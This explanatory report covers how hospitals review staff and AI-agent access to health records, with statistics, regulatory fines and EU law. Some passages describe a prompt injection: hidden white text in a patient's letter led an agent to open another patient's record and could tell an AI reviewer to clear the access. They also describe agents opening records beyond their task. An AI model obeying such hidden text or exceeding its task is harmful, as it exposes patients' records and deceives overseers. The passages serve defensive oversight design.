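A hospital can use its own review records to check whether reviewers tire during a session. If it shuffles the flags, the first ten in a session should contain about as many improper accesses as the last ten. A reviewer who refers 4% of the early flags for further investigation and 1% of the late ones is probably tiring. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 420 early flags and 420 late ones, or two months of daily sessions.

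### Trusting a well-written summary

Some screening software could use a language model to summarise each flag for the reviewer. For Reid's access to Anna Costa's record, it might write:

> Nurse Reid, who recently cared for Ms Costa on Ward 9, viewed her chart during a rostered shift to follow up on her recovery.

The summary is correct about the ward, the shift and the chart, but the reason it gives is a guess, and it leaves out the psychiatric letter. A reviewer who read only this sentence would probably close the case.

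The best evidence on this comes from outside medicine. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 online workers checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. Those who read the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

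Si and colleagues reduced the overreliance by having the model argue both for and against each claim, although people still did no better than with the search engine. In Reid's case, the argument against him would have to mention the letter, because it is the strongest evidence against him in the log. The software should also link every statement to a log entry or other record. "To follow up on her recovery" would have no link, so the reviewer could see that it was a guess.

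### Judging the person instead of the access

A reviewer who has caught an employee once may see that employee's next access as another violation. The evidence for this is observational. In the Boston data, the officers labelled each user's accesses either all as violations or all as proper. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the officers' habit of starting from suspicious users, but that may not be the whole explanation.

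The 1,504 labels average about five per user. Even a habitual snoop spends most of the day on ordinary work. If half of a snoop's accesses were improper, five chosen at random would all be improper only one time in 32. So either the officers drew their samples from a narrow group, such as accesses to relatives' records, or they sometimes applied a verdict on the person to everything that person had opened. Menon and colleagues don't report rechecking individual labels, so we can't tell from the data which happened.

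Labels like these can also damage the screening software. A program that learns from them will give a high score to any record a previously sanctioned nurse opens, and a low score to those opened by a colleague nobody has suspected. Reviewers then see more flags about the sanctioned nurse and may take them as confirmation of their suspicion. Menon and colleagues also found that officers tended to label conspicuous violations, so the program gets few examples of subtle ones.

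The remedy is to select accesses instead of users and make a separate finding on each. At the first reading, the software can replace names with what the reviewer needs to know, such as "nurse, Ward 9" and "patient works at this hospital". If a surname rule flagged the access, the software can indicate that the surnames match without showing them. The reviewer will learn the name before any interview, but only after recording a provisional finding. Earlier offences should count when the hospital decides the penalty, but they are weaker evidence that the latest access was improper.

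### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is an invented or known improper access that a hospital places among the accesses under review to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The mammograms in Evans and colleagues' study were also seeded cases.

A test case added directly to the reviewer's list tests only the reviewer. To test the screening software too, an analyst can log in with a test account and open a fictitious patient's record, which leaves a genuine entry in the audit log. Nobody should write false entries into the log, because the hospital may need it as evidence against a real employee.

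Half of the seeded cases should be innocent accesses that look suspicious, such as a bed manager opening a colleague's chart to find that colleague a bed. Without them, a reviewer who judged every access improper would get a perfect score. The cases should end at the desk checks, unless a few managers have agreed to answer the reviewer's calls as if the case were real.

A small test gives only a rough answer. Each row below has the same catch rate of 90%:

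| Improper seeded cases | Caught | 95% range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |

Adding all 50 test cases at once would distort the test, because improper accesses would stop being rare and reviewers would do better than usual. Adding five a month would take ten months, but it would raise the number of improper accesses among the illustrative hospital's flags only from 80 to 85, which no reviewer would notice.

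Seeded cases also let the hospital estimate how many real violations it misses. Suppose analysts put 50 invented improper accesses through the whole process, and the software and reviewers catch 28 of them, or 56%. If the same process finds 56 real violations in a month, the likely total is 56 ÷ 0.56 = 100. But this assumes that real violations are as likely to be caught as invented ones. If they are only half as likely, the likely total is 200. If an analyst invents only cases with shared surnames, a surname rule will catch them, and the hospital will underestimate how many real violations it misses.

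Hospitals that use AI agents should also test reviewers on cases involving agents. An analyst could copy the Peter Hale case by hiding an instruction in white text in a fictitious patient's letter, then giving the reviewer the agent's log and all the documents it read. The reviewer fails if they blame the model's own choice without finding the hidden instruction.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another reviewer judges the same case without knowing the first finding. The barrister's check at Nottingham was not blind, because the barrister received only cases that the trust had already cleared.

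Suppose that two reviewers, A and B, independently judge 200 flags:

| | B: improper | B: proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: improper | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| A: proper | 4 | 182 | 186 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

They agree on 190 of the 200 cases, or 95%. Most of this agreement is about obviously proper accesses, however, and two people who cleared nearly everything at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

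kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Reviewer A finds 7% of the accesses improper and reviewer B finds 6%. By chance, they would both choose "improper" in 0.07 × 0.06 = 0.4% of cases and both choose "proper" in 0.93 × 0.94 = 87.4%. The expected agreement is therefore 87.8%. Their observed agreement is 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.878) ÷ (1 − 0.878), or about 0.59. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

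The raw counts are easier to act on. At least one reviewer found against the employee in 18 cases, and both did in eight. In the other ten, the result would have depended on which reviewer handled the case. A third person should decide those ten, and the office should work out why the reviewers differed. If most of them involve staff following up former patients, the hospital needs a clearer rule about that more than better reviewers.

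Kappa tends to fall when nearly every case has the same answer, so an office should compare kappa scores only between samples with a similar share of improper accesses.

Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. If neither knows that bed managers open the records of patients they never meet as part of their job, both will find against a bed manager who does so. Pairing a privacy officer with a nurse makes it less likely that both reviewers lack the same knowledge. The second reviewer should also sometimes search the rota and appointments independently, because the first reviewer's file may leave out whatever that reviewer overlooked.

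### Checking accesses that nobody flagged

A hospital can't use second reviews or cases added to a reviewer's list to learn about real improper accesses that the software never flagged. In the illustrative month, the software flags 5,080 of 1,000,000 accesses and leaves 994,920 unflagged. Twenty of those are improper, but the hospital doesn't know that. It can only check a random sample of the unflagged accesses and calculate how many missed violations would be consistent with the result.

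Suppose reviewers check 3,000 unflagged accesses and find nothing improper. If a share *q* of all unflagged accesses is improper, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *q* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 3,000 checks the limit is 0.1%, which still allows nearly 1,000 missed violations among 994,920 accesses.

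| Checks, all clean | Upper limit on the improper share | Missed violations it allows | Hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 9,900 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | nearly 1,000 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 | 2,500 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | about 20 | 12,500 |

The table assumes 5 minutes per check, because an appointment or a ward list will explain most unflagged accesses. Even so, the last row would take seven full-time reviewers a year, and it probably wouldn't give a clean result. If the software had missed 20 violations, a sample of 150,000 would contain about three, and finding three would raise the upper limit to about 50.

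Reviewers' mistakes increase the number of violations that could have been missed. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the improper accesses they look at, there could be as many as about 1,400 missed violations after 3,000 checks that found none, instead of nearly 1,000.

A stratified sample, which divides the accesses into groups and samples each one separately, can put more checks where violations are most likely. One group could be unflagged accesses to the records of staff, well-known patients and people who died more than a year ago. Menon and colleagues' software rated the last kind of record as high risk. If this group has 20,000 accesses and reviewers make all 3,000 checks there without finding a violation, the limit for the group is about 20 missed violations. Reaching the same limit for the whole log would take 150,000 checks.

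The other 974,920 accesses remain unchecked. If the hospital moved 600 of the 3,000 checks to them and still found nothing, the limit for that larger group would be almost 4,900, far worse than under simple random sampling. Stratification therefore gives a good limit for the records the hospital worries about most but a poor one for the total. To say anything useful about the total, the hospital has to assume that nearly all snooping involves the riskier records. That is plausible for snooping on celebrities and colleagues, but not when a clerk looks up an ex-partner.

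When a stratified sample finds improper accesses, the hospital has to scale up the results for each group separately. If reviewers find three improper accesses in 2,400 checks of the group of 20,000, the estimate for that group is about 25. Dividing three by all the checks in both groups and applying that rate to the whole log would greatly overstate the total.

A year's programme could consist of 100 seeded cases, half of them innocent, 200 second reviews and 3,000 checks of the riskier unflagged accesses. At 20 minutes for each case and second review and 5 minutes for each check, this would take 350 hours. The eleven reviewers in the illustrative hospital could easily fit this in. An office with one reviewer would lose more than two months of ordinary work, and would do better to keep all the seeded cases but do only a fifth as many second reviews and checks, which would take about 97 hours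 in total.

### What regulators have judged inadequate

The Dutch data protection authority has described in unusual detail how much log review is too little. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019) fined the HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000 for not reviewing its logs regularly and for letting staff log in with only a password. The hospital had found that 197 employees had opened the record of a well-known Dutch person, 100 of them improperly, a figure it later corrected to 85. Between January and October 2018, the hospital checked the log of only this record on its own initiative, and checked six others because patients or employees asked.

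The hospital planned to check six records a year and argued that checking more would take too much work. It estimated that the first three steps of a check, which establish who was treating the patient, took eight hours and made up a third to a half of the work. A full check would therefore take 16 to 24 hours, and six would take at most 144 hours a year. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared the six records with the hospital's 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits in 2017 and found the plan inadequate. It did not accept lack of time as an excuse.

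The decision also requires a hospital's checks to be systematic and consistent. Random samples or responses to complaints are not enough by themselves, because neither targets the places where misuse is likely. The authority was satisfied with the hospital's plan to review all break-the-glass access every week, but wanted adequate checks on ordinary access as well. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the fine fell to €350,000 after a court ruling in 2021.

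A second Dutch hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, had a better policy, which required a sample every four weeks, but did not follow it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found that OLVG had taken two samples in fifteen and a half months and had checked eight individual records after patients' requests. Both samples covered only break-the-glass access, and the report on the first was a single page of figures and a graph, with no analysis. The authority fined OLVG €440,000, again for both log review and login security. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*, an English summary from the EU's data protection board, notes that OLVG logged access automatically, but the hospital did not check the logs often enough.

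Under OLVG's new method, software picks a random day at least once every two weeks and lists the 50 accesses from that day with the highest suspicion scores, and staff review them all. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted that the tighter procedure and more frequent checks had ended the violation. The method requires about 1,300 reviews a year, or 433 hours at 20 minutes each, which one person could manage.

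However, drawing 26 days a year may not deter much improper access, because even the most suspicious access has only about a 7% chance of review. In Yan and colleagues' model, deterring an employee from opening the record of someone with the same surname required a 16.7% chance of review. Accesses outside the top 50 are reviewed only if a patient complains or an incident prompts a separate check.

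Patients can also sue. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) comments on a Dutch judgment of September 2022 that held a hospital liable to a patient both for an employee's improper access and for its own failure to check its logs adequately.

American cases usually end in settlements, which reveal less about the standard. HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017) describes one with Memorial Healthcare System in Florida. Somebody used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012, and opened the data of 80,000 people unnoticed. Memorial had not regularly reviewed its logs, although its own risk assessments had repeatedly identified the problem since 2007. It could have found the misuse by comparing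 the accounts in the log with a list of people who had left, which takes no skill in judging cases. A hospital can test for the same weakness by adding an invented employee to its list of leavers, keeping that employee's account open, and counting the days until somebody asks about it.

BayCare Health System, also in Florida, paid $800,000 in 2025. The hospital's own checks did not start the case, just as at Nottingham, where the bereaved families' insistence exposed the breaches. HHS (2025) reports that a stranger had contacted a patient with photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. The login belonged to a former non-clinical employee of a doctor's practice that had access to BayCare's records. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* lists three failings: not implementing procedures for regular log review, allowing overly broad access, and not reducing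 security risks. BayCare did not admit liability, but it had to submit a review policy for approval and accept two years of monitoring.

Both American payments cover several failings, so they don't show how much a hospital would pay for neglecting its logs alone, and they don't set a minimum number of checks. In all four regulatory cases, the hospital had looked at its logs rarely or not regularly, so the regulator did not need to ask whether its reviewers would have recognised an improper access. A hospital that reviews 50 flags every fortnight and wrongly clears them all could satisfy the standard that OLVG met.

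## Dividing the work between software and people

The Dutch and American regulators penalised hospitals for reading their logs too rarely. Software can read every entry every day, so a hospital could address that complaint by automating nearly everything. Whether it should automate a particular task depends on the harm a mistake would do, and wrongly dismissing a nurse does far more harm than sorting a list incorrectly.

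### Four tests for each task

A hospital can ask four things about each monitoring task:

- Can somebody undo an error, and would anybody notice it?
- Do the hospital's computer systems hold the context needed to get it right?
- How fast must the response be?
- Who must answer for the result?

| Task | Undo an error? | Context in the data? | Speed needed | Who answers | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
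| Log accesses | No, a missing entry is lost | Yes | Instant | EHR system owner | Software |
| Filter out explained accesses | Yes, but few errors come to light | Mostly | A day | Privacy officer | Software, with sample checks |
| Rank flags | Yes | Partly | A day | Privacy officer | Software |
| Gather evidence | Yes | Records yes, conversations no | Days | Lead reviewer | Software fetches records, people interview |
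| Close a flag | Yes, but few errors come to light | Sometimes | Days | Lead reviewer | Software if a recorded clinical action explains the access, otherwise people |
| Pause an AI agent | Yes, except for care missed meanwhile | Usually | Seconds | Manager responsible for the agent | Software, then a person within minutes |
| Warn an employee | Partly | Sometimes | The same day | Privacy officer | Software for minor cases, in neutral words |
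| Discipline an employee | Rarely in full | No | Weeks | Line manager and HR | People |
| Change the rules | Yes, but one change affects every later access | No | Weeks, or hours in an attack | A named senior manager | People, after software has tested the change |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions a person can hold in such a system. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, as with staff discipline. Someone "on the loop" watches and steps in when something goes wrong, which suits pausing an agent. Someone "over the loop" sets the objectives and checks the overall results, which suits filtering.

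Few people would object to software that writes the log or ranks flags. The rows on closing, pausing and warning are more contentious.

### Letting software close a flag

Most flags that software wrongly closes stay closed. The log entry survives and a reviewer could reopen the case, but no reviewer has seen it. The employee has no reason to complain, and the patient doesn't know that anything happened.

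Software should therefore close a flag only on evidence that a reviewer would accept without further questions. If a nurse opened a patient's chart at 14:08 and recorded giving the patient medicine at 14:10, the software can close the flag. A patient's earlier stay on the nurse's ward is weaker evidence, as Tom Reid's case showed. The medicine record doesn't explain why the nurse opened a psychiatric letter at the same time, so the rule needs exceptions for sensitive documents.

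Suppose the hospital wants software to close 3,000 of the illustrative month's 5,080 flags, which would save 1,000 hours. The hospital could check a random 300 of the closed flags, which would take 100 hours. Even if all 300 accesses were proper, up to 1% of the closures might still be wrong, so the software might have closed up to 30 of the month's 80 flagged violations.

Testing the software on old cases takes less work and reveals more. If the hospital has 150 confirmed violations on file and the software would have closed none of them, the software probably closes fewer than 2% of similar violations, or about 1.6 of the 80. The file contains only violations that somebody recognised, so the hospital still needs to check a small random sample of closures for other kinds.

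### Pausing an agent and disciplining a person

Software that blocks an AI agent from a record outside its task has the request, the patient list and the record number, which is nearly everything a person would need to make the same decision. It also has to act quickly. The ward agent opened 30 charts in 40 seconds, or 45 a minute. Hoang's checklist for organisations that adopt anomaly detection allows two business days between an alert and its first assessment. At the ward agent's rate, an agent running without a break could open about 130,000 records in that time. Even if somebody responded after 15 minutes, it could already have opened 675.

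Disciplining a person fails the same tests. Reid's case depended on what his manager knew about follow-up on Ward 9 and on how Reid explained the psychiatric letter, and no database held either. There was also no hurry, because the log would contain the same evidence a week later. Unlike an agent, an employee has wages and a reputation to lose, and colleagues may still have doubts after the employee returns from a wrongful suspension.

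Automatic discipline is indefensible because most flags are false alarms. Even among the 580 highest-scoring flags in the illustrative month, 520 were for proper accesses. If software suspended an employee for each of these flags, about nine in ten suspensions would be wrong.

A staff login that starts copying thousands of records at 3 a.m. is a harder case. Locking the account is closer to pausing a tool than to disciplining a person, because it stops the copying without deciding who did it. The account's owner may be asleep while somebody else uses a stolen password. But if the owner is a nurse on a night shift, the lock also cuts the nurse off from the charts of patients who need care, so someone who can restore access has to be on call.

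### What a wrong pause costs

Pausing an agent can harm patients too. Suppose software checks Dr Lund's morning request against an outdated ward list, finds no match for a patient who arrived at 07:00, and stops the agent. Lund then has to read 29 charts without it, and at five minutes each, the ward round starts almost two and a half hours late. Pausing an agent that monitors laboratory results overnight is more worrying, because if nobody knows it has stopped, a dangerous potassium level may go unread until morning.

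The hospital can limit this harm by stopping as little as possible:

1. The software refuses the record that is outside the task and lets the agent continue with the others.
2. If the agent tries five such records in one request, the software stops that request.
3. If several requests go wrong in the same way, it suspends the agent's account.
4. Only a person may switch the agent off for the whole hospital, unless it is altering records or sending data outside.

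In the illustrative hospital, software that paused an agent at every flag would wrongly interrupt 167 requests a month. If doctors lost as much time to each interruption as Lund did, the total would be about 400 hours a month. If the software instead refused one record each time and the doctor opened that chart by hand, the total would be 14 hours.

The agent should never stop in the middle of a change. If it stops after cancelling an old prescription but before entering the new one, the patient has neither. The software should let the agent finish or reverse the change, then tell the person who made the request exactly what remains undone. Agents that do urgent work also need a substitute, such as a nurse who takes over the laboratory results. The hospital should rehearse this handover before it turns on automatic pausing.

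### Warning staff by email

The best evidence for an automatic response to staff comes from a trial at a large American academic medical centre, reported in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). The trial followed 444 employees whose improper accesses the centre's monitoring system had flagged between January and July 2018. About half received an email the same night saying that the system had identified them as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

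| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Further accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The gap between 2% and 40% is far too large to be chance, and the problems with the study would not easily explain it. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised but also write that the centre selected the emailed employees at random. One of the three works for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software. Their methods section also describes a statistical comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, presumably left over from another paper.

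Almost all the repeat accesses were to the record the employee had already opened. The email therefore stopped people from reopening the record of a particular relative or colleague. It is less clear whether it would stop someone who browses many strangers' records, because even the employees who got no email made only 13 further accesses to other patients' records.

The trial also can't show how such an email affects innocent staff, because the centre later confirmed that every access in the trial was a breach. In the illustrative month, emailing staff about all 5,080 flags would mean sending roughly 5,000 emails about proper accesses. A nurse who received several accusations for doing her job might learn to ignore them, or might hesitate to open a record she needed.

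The hospital can reduce that harm by taking care over how it words the warnings and when it sends them. A message might read: "At 14:10 you opened the record of a patient who shares your address. If this was for your work, you don't need to do anything." This accuses nobody, but a snoop still learns that the hospital noticed. The software should send such a message only for minor matters, such as an employee looking up a relative's appointment. If the flag suggests that someone is copying or selling data, a warning would give that person time to delete the copies.

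A second flag about the same patient should go to a reviewer. Only 2% of warned employees in the trial repeated the access, so a repeat after a warning suggests either a persistent snoop or a work reason that the software doesn't recognise. The hospital still has to tell the patient and decide whether to report a breach.

### Language models as case assistants

A language-model assistant could do much of a reviewer's desk work. For Reid's access, it would collect the log entries, the rota and Anna Costa's appointments, arrange them by time, and draft the question for Reid's manager. It could also recommend a finding or close the case.

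Fetching and arranging records is the easiest work to justify leaving to software. The reviewer can check each line against its source, and an omission does little harm if the reviewer also has the full log. A recommendation is riskier because it can replace the reviewer's own reading.

There is little evidence about such assistants beyond vendors' claims. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing reviewers with and without one on real access cases, so its effect on missed violations and false accusations is unknown. The fact-checking experiments described earlier suggest that reviewers would work faster but rely too much on wrong explanations. Hoang nevertheless lists an explanation of every alert as a minimum requirement. A hospital shouldn't assume that these explanations help until it has tested its reviewers on seeded cases with and without them.

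Another problem arises when the clinical AI tool and the case assistant use the same model. For example, the agent that opened the record of a patient's sister did so to check the family history. If its model treated that as a good reason, the case assistant may do the same and close the case.

It is worse when an agent and its AI reviewer are vulnerable to the same attack. The white text in Peter Hale's letter tricked an agent into opening Julia Marsh's record. An AI assistant investigating that access has to read the same letter, and Hale could have added a second hidden sentence telling any AI reviewer to report that the referral was legitimate.

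A second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose two assistants each wrongly clear 20% of improper accesses. If their errors are independent, both will clear the same 4%, or 2 of 50 seeded cases, but if they share a model and make the same errors, both will clear 10 of the 50.

Using another company's model should help, though models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. Comparing the opened records with the task's patient list is a better safeguard, because ordinary code can do it without reading the letter. The hospital should also prevent the assistant from closing cases about AI agents and show the reviewer any hidden text in each document.

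### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly qualifies and suspension probably does, but a neutral email almost certainly doesn't.

There are exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent, but none fits discipline well. A hospital can have a manager decide, so automation is hardly necessary, and an employee who fears for their job can't freely refuse consent. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the employee can demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

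A manager's signature doesn't help if the manager signs everything. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that guidance from data protection authorities treats a decision as solely automated when people agree with the algorithm too often. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A hospital whose managers suspend everyone with a suspicion score above 0.95 would have trouble arguing that the managers make the decision.

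The hospital should worry more about a reviewer who accepts 98% of a case assistant's recommendations to refer staff for discipline than about reviewers who clear 98% of flags, as in the illustrative month. Reviewers who clear that many flags are plainly not deferring to the software.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) sets the proposed changes beside the current text. According to the campaign group EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. That would remove the main obstacle for an employer who claimed that automatic discipline was necessary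 for the employment contract.

Member states seem less keen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents their governments, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own. The present Article 22 applies until those talks finish. British hospitals need separate advice because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version.

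### Does the EU AI Act treat screening software as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those for the uses listed in its Annex III. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. It also requires employers to inform staff and their representatives before using such a system at work.

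These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. It also relaxes the Act's general training duty, so employers must now support staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. The change doesn't allow a hospital to appoint an untrained reviewer, because Article 26 separately requires competence.

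Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. Whether this includes software that screens access logs is a matter of interpretation. The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft is not binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark. A hospital can work through five questions:

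| Question | What the law or draft guidelines provide | Screening software |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI? | The Act leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people | A surname rule probably isn't AI, but a model trained on judged cases is |
| Does it monitor behaviour? | Behaviour includes following workplace rules, and monitoring without evaluation is enough | Yes |
| Is it only for legal compliance? | Software used exclusively to meet an outside legal duty is not covered, unless the employer also uses it to monitor or evaluate staff | Probably fails, because hospitals use flags to discipline staff |
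| Does it do only a minor or preparatory task? | A supplier can then claim an exemption, but never for a system that profiles people | Probably fails, because it scores people's behaviour |
| Does human review change the answer? | Adding a person does not by itself lower the classification | No |

The exclusion for legal compliance is the one whose application is least clear. Hospitals have a legal duty to protect records, and a supplier could argue that its software serves only that duty. The European Commission's example of this exclusion is logging transactions to comply with rules on market abuse. But once a hospital puts a flag into a disciplinary file, it is also using the software to judge an employee's conduct. A similar exclusion for software that protects company assets applies only if that is the software's sole purpose.

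A supplier would have a weak case for arguing that its software does not profile people, only scores accesses, if the score includes a term for the user's own history, as Menon and colleagues' does. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) also reads the draft as denying the exemption to monitoring tools that score behaviour.

The draft suggests that software should not count as high-risk if it helps workers avoid mistakes and alerts only the worker. A message shown to a nurse, such as "This patient is not on your ward. Continue?", might qualify for this exclusion if no manager or reviewer saw it. The emails in Jiang and colleagues' trial would not qualify, because the hospital kept the results and later used them for discipline.

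Hospitals in the EU should therefore treat AI software that screens staff accesses as high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that an organisation that builds an agent for a high-risk purpose can take on the duties of a supplier, so a hospital should take legal advice before turning a general language model into a case assistant. Software that checks only what AI agents open is probably outside point 4(b), since an agent is not a worker, unless the hospital also uses the software to judge the staff who make the requests.

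### Can a human check make bad software look safe?

The AI Act relies on competent people to catch a system's errors. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that this reliance is misplaced, because most research suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe to use and by shifting the blame from the leaders who chose it to the employees who operate it.

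Green's clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by police facial recognition software. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The same could happen in a privacy office. If managers give one reviewer 5,080 flags a month and a violation gets through, they can blame the reviewer who signed the file, even though the software and the staffing made a miss almost certain.

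Green proposes instead that institutions justify the whole arrangement before they use it. An agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, and then get public approval. For a hospital, this would mean testing the software and reviewers together on seeded cases before buying the software. Staff representatives and patients could then see the results.

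Later researchers have accepted much of the criticism without giving up on human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) responds to the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems. It argues that effectiveness depends on conditions an organisation can change, such as the system's design and the overseer's abilities, motives and working environment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of a wider safety system because it can't deal with every risk. Both replies are reasonable, but a hospital still has to show that its own oversight works. A reviewer who has two minutes per flag and no power to change the rules doesn't meet the conditions for effective oversight.

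*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a more concrete test with two parts. "Tracking" means the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. If reviewers clear the same bed managers every week and the software keeps flagging them, the hospital fails this part. "Tracing" means someone who understands the system and can influence it is responsible for what it does. A reviewer who can't see or change the cut-off shouldn't be blamed for missing what falls below it.

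Green's cases also differ from the work of a privacy office. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged a pretrial case file with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate. Those participants could only reread the file, whereas a privacy reviewer can call the ward. Green's criticism applies most strongly to a reviewer who has only the log and the software's score.

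### What the case for near-full automation gets right

Monitoring is already almost fully automatic, measured by number of accesses. In the illustrative month, software alone handles 994,920 of 1,000,000 accesses, or 99.5%. Nobody proposes having people review those instead. The HagaZiekenhuis planned to check six records a year by hand, fewer than almost any working software would have covered.

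Supporters of automation are also right that adding a person can make a decision worse. Green cites substantial evidence that people who override algorithms tend to make the result worse. A tired, rushed reviewer who looks at the same data as the software may only delay the decision. Software can also apply the same rule to a consultant and a cleaner, which a manager may find difficult.

Human checks are therefore most useful when the reviewer can find information the software doesn't have. For example, asking the ward whether an employee swapped shifts may save an innocent person's job. Having a second person confirm that an appointment is in the database adds almost nothing, so hospitals could drop many of these checks and use the time to make inquiries that software can't.

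The case for automation does not extend to disciplinary decisions, which often depend on facts that people know but have not recorded, or to changes to the rules. Software can calculate that a higher cut-off would save 500 hours and miss 12 violations, but a person has to decide whether that is fair to the 12 patients and be available to explain the decision when one of them asks.

### A complete allocation for one hospital

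The illustrative hospital has 1,000,000 staff accesses a month, another 1,000,000 by AI agents, and now two full-time reviewers with 300 hours between them. It could divide the work like this:

| Task | Software | Person in charge | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Records every access by staff and agents | EHR system owner | Monthly test with fictitious patients |
| Filter | Sets aside accesses with a recorded work reason | Log analyst | Never for psychiatric notes or the records of staff |
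| Rank | Scores the remaining flags | Log analyst | The 580 strongest go to reviewers |
| Gather evidence | Collects log entries, rotas and appointments | Lead reviewer | Every statement links to its source |
| Close | Closes a flag if the user recorded treating that patient within the hour | Lead reviewer | Never for sensitive documents or AI agents |
| Pause an agent | Refuses records outside the task, then stops the request | On-call clinical systems manager | A person responds within 15 minutes |
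| Warn | Sends a neutral message in minor cases | Privacy officer | A second flag goes to a reviewer |
| Discipline | Nothing | Line manager, with HR | Only after the lead reviewer's written finding |
| Change thresholds | Replays past months under the new setting | Caldicott Guardian | Written reasons before the change |

Each month, the 580 staff flags take 193 hours to review and the 167 flags on agents' requests take 56. The yearly programme of seeded cases, second reviews and checks of unflagged accesses takes 29 hours a month. That leaves 22 hours, enough to review 66 of the 4,500 weaker flags, chosen at random. Snooping that falls in that group has a 1.5% chance of review, far below the 16.7% that deterrence required in the Vanderbilt example. Reaching 16.7% would take 750 reviews a month, or nearly two more reviewers. The board should see these figures when it sets the budget, so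 that it knows how much deterrence it is giving up.

The rules for changing a threshold should depend on the direction of the change. Lowering it adds flags and keeps all the existing ones, so the security team may do this at once during an attack. Raising it leaves some accesses unflagged, and the privacy office has a motive to do this when its backlog grows. The log analyst can propose raising a threshold, but the Caldicott Guardian must approve it after seeing which past violations the new setting would have missed. Nobody in the privacy office or IT may exempt a named person from screening. An exemption for a chief executive, for instance, should need a decision by the board.

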